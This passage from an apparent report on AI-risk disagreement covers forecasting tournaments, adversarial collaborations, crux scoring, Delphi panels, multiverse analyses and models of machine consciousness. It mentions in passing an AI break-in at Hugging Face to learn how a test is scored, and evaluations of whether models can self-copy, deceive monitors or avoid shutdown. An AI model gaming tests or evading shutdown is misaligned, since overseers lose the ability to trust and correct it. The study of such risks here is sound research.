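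Narayanan's position has also shifted. In September 2025, the guide on AI as Normal Technology said that recursive self-improvement wasn't a crux for its authors, but acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. That makes it easier to say what would count against the framework, though Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

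The two sides still read the same evidence differently. Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI now does. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from what appears to be the same chart and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan thinks the chart doesn't support that forecast. In software companies, AI came to write nearly all the code, but people still had to do the parts of the job that are hard to specify, and the benefits to users remain unclear. Narayanan expects the same in research, because AI can take over a task without automating the whole process or speeding up progress.

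Tom Davidson (2026) breaks this dispute into smaller questions in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately support the idea that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. The doubling in speed rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would quickly cancel the benefit of extra research labour, but a shortage could still arise later. The doubling also provides little evidence about the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, which lie in hospitals, courts and factories.

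Some of the disagreement is now concrete enough to test. In the Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, that prediction could hold only for manual jobs. If it can't, the result will count less against the other team, because a forecast of 35–65% allows for failure. A better test of that team's worldview would be whether progress accelerates once AI does nearly all of a company's research, as its causal account implies.

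## Do debate, forecasting and track records bring assessors closer together?

People can agree on the text of an article more easily than on a probability. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has recorded people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after long periods of argument. It has also begun to check their shorter-range forecasts against what happens.

### The 2022 tournament

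The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed their forecasts in teams, with experts and superforecasters kept apart.
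3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each mixed team read the arguments of another mixed team.

Participants could revise their forecasts as they went, and the organisers offered money for persuasive written arguments. The organisers couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so for distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for accurate predictions.

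In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

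*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which rational people can't disagree if they have identical priors and their conclusions are common knowledge. The theorem makes the disagreement between the experts and superforecasters look strange, but the same paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the two groups had probably thought differently about AI for years.

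Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is good evidence of bias, because the other participants' views could be checked. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, since someone who expects the danger to arrive in 2060 has no reason to predict disaster by 2025. People can also continue to disagree widely without any bias, as Ruth and Omar did while following Bayes' rule.

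Some participants had more practical explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wonders whether strong team identities made people stubborn. Recruitment may have mattered too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect their different social circles.

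Reciprocal scoring didn't settle who was right. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk, and the best fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at only 0.24%. But that fifth was just five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom knew one another's thinking from earlier projects.

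In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap in percentage points grew. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament did, but it suggests that most of the disagreement was about what happens after such AI exists.

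The groups were closer on what to do. When asked in Hadshar's survey how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still think too few people are working to prevent it.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

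On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than there was. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
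| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but it is unclear how strongly this supports their view of AI progress. On each of the four questions, they gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same few years of improvement in the same kind of technology. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

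The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists simply expect a lot from technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate here.

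The typical member of each group did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made these methods harder to beat. Although debate had changed few minds, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the individual forecasts.

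The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to tell whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. A worried reader could object that only the AI questions matter, and that the more worried group did better on those. A sceptic could answer that four related questions are too few, and that good judgement on a wide range of subjects is a better guide. This is another case of the reference class problem, since they disagree about which set of questions to judge the forecasters by.

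Whether forecasters learn from their mistakes may be a more useful test than a single score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Both AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it.

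AI progress since mid-2025, including the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, has made the underestimate look worse. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would be a serious failure for both groups, but it would be much better evidence of how fast AI advances than of whether people can control it.

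### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team described it first in a long report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and then, in December 2025, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They found the concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

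The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this narrowly as extinction or an almost total collapse lasting at least a million years, so a comfortable life under permanent AI rule would not count.

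| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that debate narrowed the disagreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the two sides disagreed:

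1. *They hadn't engaged with or understood each other.* There was moderate evidence against this. Participants spent a long time on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well.
2. *They expected different things by 2030.* This explained little of the disagreement, at least on the questions the project examined.
3. *They expected different things in the longer term.* There was substantial evidence for this. The groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.
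4. *They had different worldviews that went beyond AI.* The disagreement often led back to these. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

The evidence on the first hypothesis has a small weakness. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the concerned group described its own position, its first point was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' account of the concerned position left this out. The omission is important because the missing point reverses the direction of the argument, much as Cappelen and colleagues did with their survival stories.

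The groups also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Another reader suggested that the concerned group had little choice but to rely on them, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. A third replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, and that most long arguments about the future turn out wrong. The reply is fair, but it gives reason to doubt both sides, because a confident forecast of survival also needs reasons why powerful AI will remain harmless.

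It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

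### How to score a crux

Participants in the AI project spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They wanted ones with an answer by 2030. To score a candidate, a person gives three probabilities: that the answer will be yes, that there will be a catastrophe if it is yes, and that there will be one if it is no. Writing *C* for a yes and *U* for the catastrophe, these have to fit the person's present estimate:

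P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their belief. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and would keep it there whether or not a deadly cyberattack occurred. For that person, the question of whether such an attack will occur has a value of zero.

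Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a much better crux. A concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. One can compare this with asking an oracle who knows whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

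The person's uncertainty starts at 0.81 bits. The answer to the crux would change it to 0.34 or 0.88 bits, or 0.77 on average. The oracle would reduce it to zero, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In each group, at least half the participants had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer to a question should change the gap between two people's views. Suppose Carla is worried, Sam is sceptical, and the question is whether an independent evaluator will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

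| | Carla | Sam | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 20% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Risk if yes | 30% | 4% | 26 |
| Risk if no | 20% | 0.25% | 19.75 |

A yes would widen the gap to 26 points, even though it would quadruple Sam's estimate, because Carla's would rise by more points. A no would narrow the gap to 19.75 points. With Carla's 50% chance of a yes, the expected gap is (0.5 × 26) + (0.5 × 19.75), or about 22.9 points. With Sam's 20%, it is 21. Both are below the current gap, so Carla and Sam should each expect the answer to bring them a little closer.

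The expected gap shrinks only because they disagree about the chance of a yes. If they agreed on that chance, and Carla remained the more worried whatever the answer, the expected gap would be the same as the present gap. A good crux for bringing people together is therefore usually a question on which they already make different predictions, so that the answer will surprise at least one of them.

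The project's best crux of this kind, which closely resembled Carla and Sam's, was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as self-copying and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, closing about 5% of it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real-world demonstration of the general kind the sceptics had asked for, but breaking into a company to learn how a test is scored isn't the same as surviving independently and resisting shutdown.

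Five percent is disappointing, but the institute points out that a single question that would close most of the gap is unlikely to exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but their effects can't be added up because nobody asked how the answers were related.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's views were mostly about research on making AI safe, while those most likely to change the sceptics' views were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. News that greatly reassured one group might therefore mean little to the other. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy, though often debated, were unlikely to change either group's views much.

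The question of whether their own peers would change their minds was highly informative for each group. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something. Conformity could also explain it. In either case, debate between the two groups may have less effect than a few respected people changing sides.

### Agreement over a thousand years

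The same 22 people came close to agreeing when Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to do severe damage within the next thousand years. They counted extinction, a halving of the population caused by misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being below 4 out of 10 as severe damage. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

The concerned group's median was twice as high on the broad question as on the narrow one, and the sceptics' was 250 times as high. The broad question covered both a longer period and a wider list of harms, so these medians don't show how much each change contributed to the increase. Other answers suggest that time mattered a great deal. The groups gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass people by 2100 in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would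 replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

"Sceptic" is therefore a misleading label for many of them, since they took the danger seriously but expected it to arrive slowly. The agreement is still fragile, because no one has a record of accuracy over a thousand years and someone with only a vague unease could easily answer 30%. It also leaves open the most pressing decision, whether to work on the problem now. Leaving it to other people is reasonable for someone who expects four centuries of warning, but not for someone who expects two decades.

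### Three rounds of a Delphi study

The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, is meant to give experts the benefits of group discussion without the pressure of a meeting. They answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In the largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

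The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10%.

These figures are averages, and an average of 10% could arise even if one expert in ten was certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues set no threshold for consensus on severity, because each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm instead of choosing one. They report that experts differed sharply in how many points they gave to catastrophe. Even after three rounds, no risk was among the top three concerns of more than 26.8% of the experts.

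Experts agreed more about which groups of people and organisations are vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5, and Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if more than 60% chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it. 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 met this standard, but only 14% of those with a median of 3 did.

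The agreement on extreme cases is real, but the scale exaggerates how much it exceeds agreement on middle cases. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement, while a median of 3 is possible even if very few chose 3.

Agreement at the end also doesn't prove that the rounds produced it. The experts may have agreed from the start, for instance, that the public is exposed to fraud. Others may have moved toward the majority view because it was the majority view, since they could still see how many people held it even though the answers were anonymous. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. A fair test of the method would compare the spread of answers in the first and last rounds, and ideally include a group that answered three times without seeing anyone else's views.

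Agreement within a panel does not make its ratings accurate, because it cannot correct for who joined. Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting record, and they acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, and people often specialise in what alarms them.

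The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. The pilot set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but the team raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, and the AI experts gave it a 0.35% chance by 2030. The two panels' figures are therefore compatible, though a headline could easily make them look contradictory.

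The shared scale also had no category for one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves. All ten types of harm on the scale concerned people, property, society or the environment. Some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. Using the same framework made the experts' answers comparable, but it gave them no way to express disagreement about how severe harm to AI systems would be.

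### An hour with an audience

People do change their minds about AI risk, mostly when they don't already hold a firm view. Some of the audience surveyed at Harvard in March 2026 answered again after the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which the host raised objections, and questions from the floor. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from about 50% to about 70%.

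| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The event raised the audience's average estimate of the risk but did not bring their estimates closer together. Beforehand, people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who knew little were more worried than the others. The self-described experts appeared to become less worried, but this may mean nothing because only two of the ten changed their answers. The pattern among everyone else is clear.

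Confidence also rose, most of all among newcomers. They had heard new arguments, which is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, but an hour with one persuasive speaker is a weak basis for more certainty about the future of humanity, even if the host challenges him well. A sceptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers the other way, but nobody tested this. Some people may also have felt they should report more concern after a talk about extinction, even in anonymous answers.

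The results are more consistent with the tournament's than they first appear. Experts and superforecasters who have already heard the main arguments barely change their views when they hear them again, while people new to the arguments do change theirs. Whoever speaks first may strongly influence what those people conclude.

### Bringing AI into the argument

Adversarial collaboration is slow and tiring, so researchers have begun to use AI to help. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI this way in a dispute in psychology about whether members of minorities stand out so much that people overestimate their numbers. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament and the AI project, is also one of the paper's researchers.

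That kind of dispute suits the method. The two sides can show volunteers a crowd of faces, ask how many belonged to a minority, and compare the answers with the true number. Disputes about extinction have no true number to check against, so an AI assistant could at best help people find intermediate questions and keep track of what each side has conceded. The assistant would also bring its own assumptions. Models from 33 developers gave similar estimates of the risk from AI, and an assistant with a settled view might pull both sides toward that view for reasons unconnected to the evidence. The two sides could reduce this danger by checking its summaries of their arguments and not letting it judge who won.

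### What can be settled in time

Disputes about how fast AI is improving are the easiest to settle. Forecasters have already been wrong in some of them, and more will be settled when forecasts for 2030 can be checked against what happened. Tests can also show whether a particular model can copy itself or deceive its monitors, although people may still argue about how good the tests are.

The dispute over human control is harder to settle, but evidence could still arrive before any catastrophe. Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to outdo people at most mental work this century. If that happens and people remain firmly in charge for several decades, the concerned group's date of 2045 will look badly wrong, and its members ought to become less worried. Evidence that people can't keep control of such AI would be less helpful, because the clearest proof would be an actual loss of control,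 and by then it might be too late to use that evidence. Smaller failures could give a warning, but only if people had agreed beforehand which failures would count.

To test indirectly how far to trust long theoretical arguments, the institute suggests checking whether people who rely on them are better or worse forecasters in general. A clear result would help, though someone could always reply that superintelligent AI is unlike anything in the test.

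Other disagreements would remain even if every forecast were perfect. Saeri and colleagues note that experts can mostly look for better data when they disagree about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility are often about what people owe one another. Perfect forecasts also wouldn't settle how much danger is acceptable. One of the 2023 sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". Someone who agreed with every number could still think a 1% risk worth taking because of the diseases AI might cure.

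## Which methods make a conclusion depend less on one framework?

When evidence and argument can't resolve a disagreement between assessors, the assessors may still reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on which of them is right. With Betz's hedging, they do this by claiming less. Belief and Plausibility show how much of an estimate reflects ignorance, and in adversarial collaboration, assessors trace a dispute to narrower questions. Other methods take the disagreement as given. Assessors can repeat an analysis under many reasonable assumptions, look for a policy that is acceptable under all of them, average the rival theories, or give different parts of the job to different people.

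### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, tested how much a result depends on who does the analysis. They gave 29 teams the same records and the same question: are soccer referees more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin? The records covered 2,053 professionals in four European countries and the 3,147 referees they had played under. The project had four main steps:

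1. Each team chose a method and analysed the data alone.
2. The teams reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results.
3. They revised their analyses and submitted final reports.
4. They compared results, argued about them by email, and checked one another's work for specific statistical flaws.

Each team estimated the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, nine found no significant difference, and none found significantly fewer.

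Bias and incompetence don't seem to explain why the teams' results varied. Team leaders' initial beliefs had a correlation of only 0.14 with their results, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few teams. Results varied about as much among the more expert teams as among the rest. The median result was 1.31 for methods that reviewers trusted and 1.28 for methods they trusted less. But the teams used 21 different combinations of background variables, such as a player's position or height, and could defend most of them.

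The analysts disagreed less than the full range of estimates suggests. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.02 and 1.48. The two highest were very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for one of them ran from 0.11 to 78.66. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and that its cause was unknown.

The question was also ambiguous. "More likely" could refer to the raw difference between players, or to the difference that remains after adjusting for position, build and other factors, which is closer to what people mean by discrimination. When sociologists later used the second meaning and ran 486 versions of the analysis, every estimate was above 1, and their standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Much of the apparent dependence on the analyst had come from teams answering different questions.

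Even that agreement could be mistaken. The same sociologists calculated that a fairly weak influence missing from the records, such as how many minutes each man played, could make the effect statistically insignificant. All 486 versions lacked the same information. An AI company that gave one set of logs to 29 evaluators would learn how much the evaluators' choices affected the results, but not about behaviour the logs didn't record.

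### Every version of a fairness test

Multiverse analysis does the same job with one team and a computer. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used it on software that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance:

1. They listed the choices a developer makes, including ones that developers often make out of habit, such as whether to sort ages into bands.
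2. They listed several options for each choice.
3. They built a model for every combination of options. Nine choices produced 61,440 models.
4. They measured how accurate and how fair each model was.
5. They calculated which choices accounted for most of the variation in fairness.

Their fairness score compares racial groups on the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labels as insured. They found the largest gap between groups on each rate, and the score is the larger of the two gaps. A score of 0 means the groups have equal rates, and 1 means they are as unequal as possible.

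The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and models that predicted about equally well could have very different scores. The most influential factor was a seemingly routine choice, how the developer split the data into training and testing sets, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation. Its interaction with the cut-off for a positive prediction accounted for another 31.3%.

Simson and colleagues then tested every model in 28 ways, changing only which people they included and how they grouped them by race. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the standard test and a perfect 0 on another. A company could therefore run all 28 tests and publish only the most flattering result, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". They recommend publishing the whole set of results.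 The analysis need not take much computing, because a random 1% of the models was enough to identify the choices that mattered most.

These figures probably overstate how much reasonable evaluators would disagree. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a score based on the largest gap between any two groups can depend on a handful of people. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of the options, such as leaving small groups out of the test, and included them only to show their effect. Removing the bad options would make the range more meaningful, but someone has to decide which ones are bad. Simson and colleagues acknowledge that the list of possible choices is endless, and that working at Western institutions influenced which ones they examined.

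### Policies that every framework can accept

People who disagree about a risk don't have to settle the disagreement if they can find a policy that all of them can live with. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for this purpose. It usually goes like this:

1. List some policies, and the assumptions that people disagree about.
2. Work out how well each policy would do under each set of assumptions.
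3. Identify the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Change the policies to cover those failures, and test them again.
5. Show the people in charge the trade-offs that remain.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, whose future flow was uncertain because climate projections differed. Some measures, such as saving water in cities and on farms, made sense under nearly all the projections. More expensive ones could wait until the river showed signs of drying up.

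The following table uses invented numbers to apply the idea to AI. Each column shows how someone with a particular priority would score three policies, from 0 (terrible) to 100 (ideal).

| Policy | Preventing catastrophe | Reducing present harm | Faster growth and new medicines | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt large training runs | 95 | 70 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| No new rules | 10 | 25 | 100 | 45 | 10 |
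| Staged release with outside tests | 55 | 55 | 50 | 53 | 50 |

The halt has the highest average because it scores very well under two of the three priorities. Staged release doesn't rank first under any priority, but its lowest score is much higher than the other policies' lowest scores. It is also never more than 50 points below the top-scoring policy under any priority, while the halt and no new rules each fall as much as 85 points short.

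Adding one more framework can change the robust choice. Suppose a fourth person thinks it is simply wrong to build machines more capable than people, and scores the halt 90, no new rules 0 and staged release 10. The lowest scores are now 15 for the halt, 0 for no new rules and 10 for staged release, so the halt wins by that measure. Staged release still wins under the other definition of robustness, because its largest shortfall is 80 and the halt's is 85. Choosing by the lowest score also gives the most power to whoever has the most extreme view, and excluding that person requires judging their view unreasonable.

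The table also assumes that a 50 means the same to everyone. An analyst can avoid this assumption by letting each person set a pass mark on their own scale. If all three of the original people set it at 40, only staged release passes with everyone. If the person worried about catastrophe insists on 60, no policy does. The analyst can then show exactly where the conflict lies, but can't use this method to recommend a policy.

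### Weighing moral theories

Sometimes a single person is unsure which moral theory is right. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argued in a 2020 book that such a person should usually treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise expected choiceworthiness. This is the average of how good an action is according to each theory, weighted by the probability that the theory is true:

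expected choiceworthiness = P(T₁) × V₁ + P(T₂) × V₂ + …

Here P(T) is the person's probability for a theory and V is the value that theory gives the action.

Suppose a hospital could save patients by running an AI system that suffers. Its ethics adviser is 80% confident that only human interests count, in which case running the system is worth +10. The adviser gives a 20% chance to the view that a machine's suffering counts as much as a person's, in which case running it is worth −60. Not running it is worth 0 on both views. The expected choiceworthiness of running it is

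(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −60) = 8 − 12 = −4

The adviser should therefore recommend against it, despite thinking it is probably right. This can be sensible. People often avoid an action that is probably harmless because being wrong would be terrible.

However, +10 and −60 come from different theories, and neither theory provides a way to convert its units into the other's. If the second figure were −30, the total would be +2 and the advice would reverse. Some philosophers propose rescaling the theories so that their values are equally spread out, but this makes a theory on which little is at stake count as much as one on which a lot is at stake. A theory with huge stakes can also dominate the total even if it is very unlikely to be true. If the adviser gave a 0.1% chance to a theory that valued running the system at −1,000,000, that theory alone would contribute −1,000 and outweigh the other two.

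In 2009 Nick Bostrom described an alternative he was developing with Ord, called a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on many issues. A theory with a 0.1% chance of being right gets one delegate in a thousand, however dramatic its claims. In the hospital case, 80 of 100 delegates would favour running the system and could outvote the other 20. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so that the majority would have a reason to compromise. The 20 might agree to support the majority on another issue if, in return, the hospital ran the system only when lives were at risk.

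The delegates are hypothetical, so whoever imagines the bargaining has to decide what each side would accept. The result can also depend on which issues are on the agenda, because a minority gets little if the agenda gives it nothing to trade.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

Theories are easier to average when they all answer the same factual question, such as whether the system in the hospital case is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that weighs rival answers to that question. Every theory in the model produces a probability, so nobody has to convert one theory's units into another's.

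1. The team chose 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser views, such as that consciousness goes with complex thinking or with similarity to living organisms.
2. They decided which of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, each stance treats as evidence, and how strong that evidence is.
3. They linked the features to 206 more specific indicators, and asked experts how likely a system was to have each one.
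4. They gave every system the same prior probability of being conscious, one in six, and updated it by Bayes' rule under each stance.
5. They averaged the 13 results, first equally and then according to how plausible 13 experts found each stance.

The table shows the median results.

| System | Equal weights | Experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 85% |
| Chickens | 47% | 49% |
| Language models from 2024 | 8% | 8% |
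| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The two sets of weights give almost identical answers, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the experts disagreed so much that their ratings partly cancelled out. Their scores for the stance based on similarity to living organisms ranged from 0 to 9 on a scale of 0 to 10. The probabilities for the language models also varied widely by stance, from 2% for that one to 57% for the one based on complex thinking, so someone who accepts only one stance has little reason to adopt the average.

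Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, mainly because the figure depends heavily on the prior. They chose a prior of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They have more confidence in their estimate of how strong the evidence is. The evidence was 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't, so someone who started at 50% should end up at about 30%. Under every prior the team tried, the four systems ranked in the same order, and the overall evidence shifted each system's probability of being conscious in the same direction.

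The 85% figure for humans is a reason to read the other figures with caution, because the model leaves out the best evidence people have of their own consciousness, which is that they experience it. The model also has no stance for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. Some indicators depend on the same dispute they are supposed to help settle. For example, whether a language model consistently "prefers" some activities depends partly on what a preference is. The data were thin, since 16 experts assessed the language models and only six answered every question. The results don't cover today's much more capable systems.

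A second model of this kind, from Legg's *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), sorts theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether they focus on a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism or its relation to its environment. The probability that current language models can be conscious ranges from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the weight given to each level and how one reads the evidence. Legg recommends stating these assumptions openly and updating the probabilities as evidence comes in. That makes it easier to see why two people disagree, but with a range this wide, the answer still depends mostly on the person who chooses the weights.

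### Separating assessment from management

Another approach gives the factual and evaluative parts of a decision to different people. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, recommended that agencies clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management. Assessors of a chemical, for example, would ask whether it causes harm, how the harm depends on the dose, how much people are exposed to, and how large the overall risk is. Managers would then decide what to do, considering costs and public values. This separation makes it harder for an official who wants a weaker rule to get one by asking for a lower estimate.

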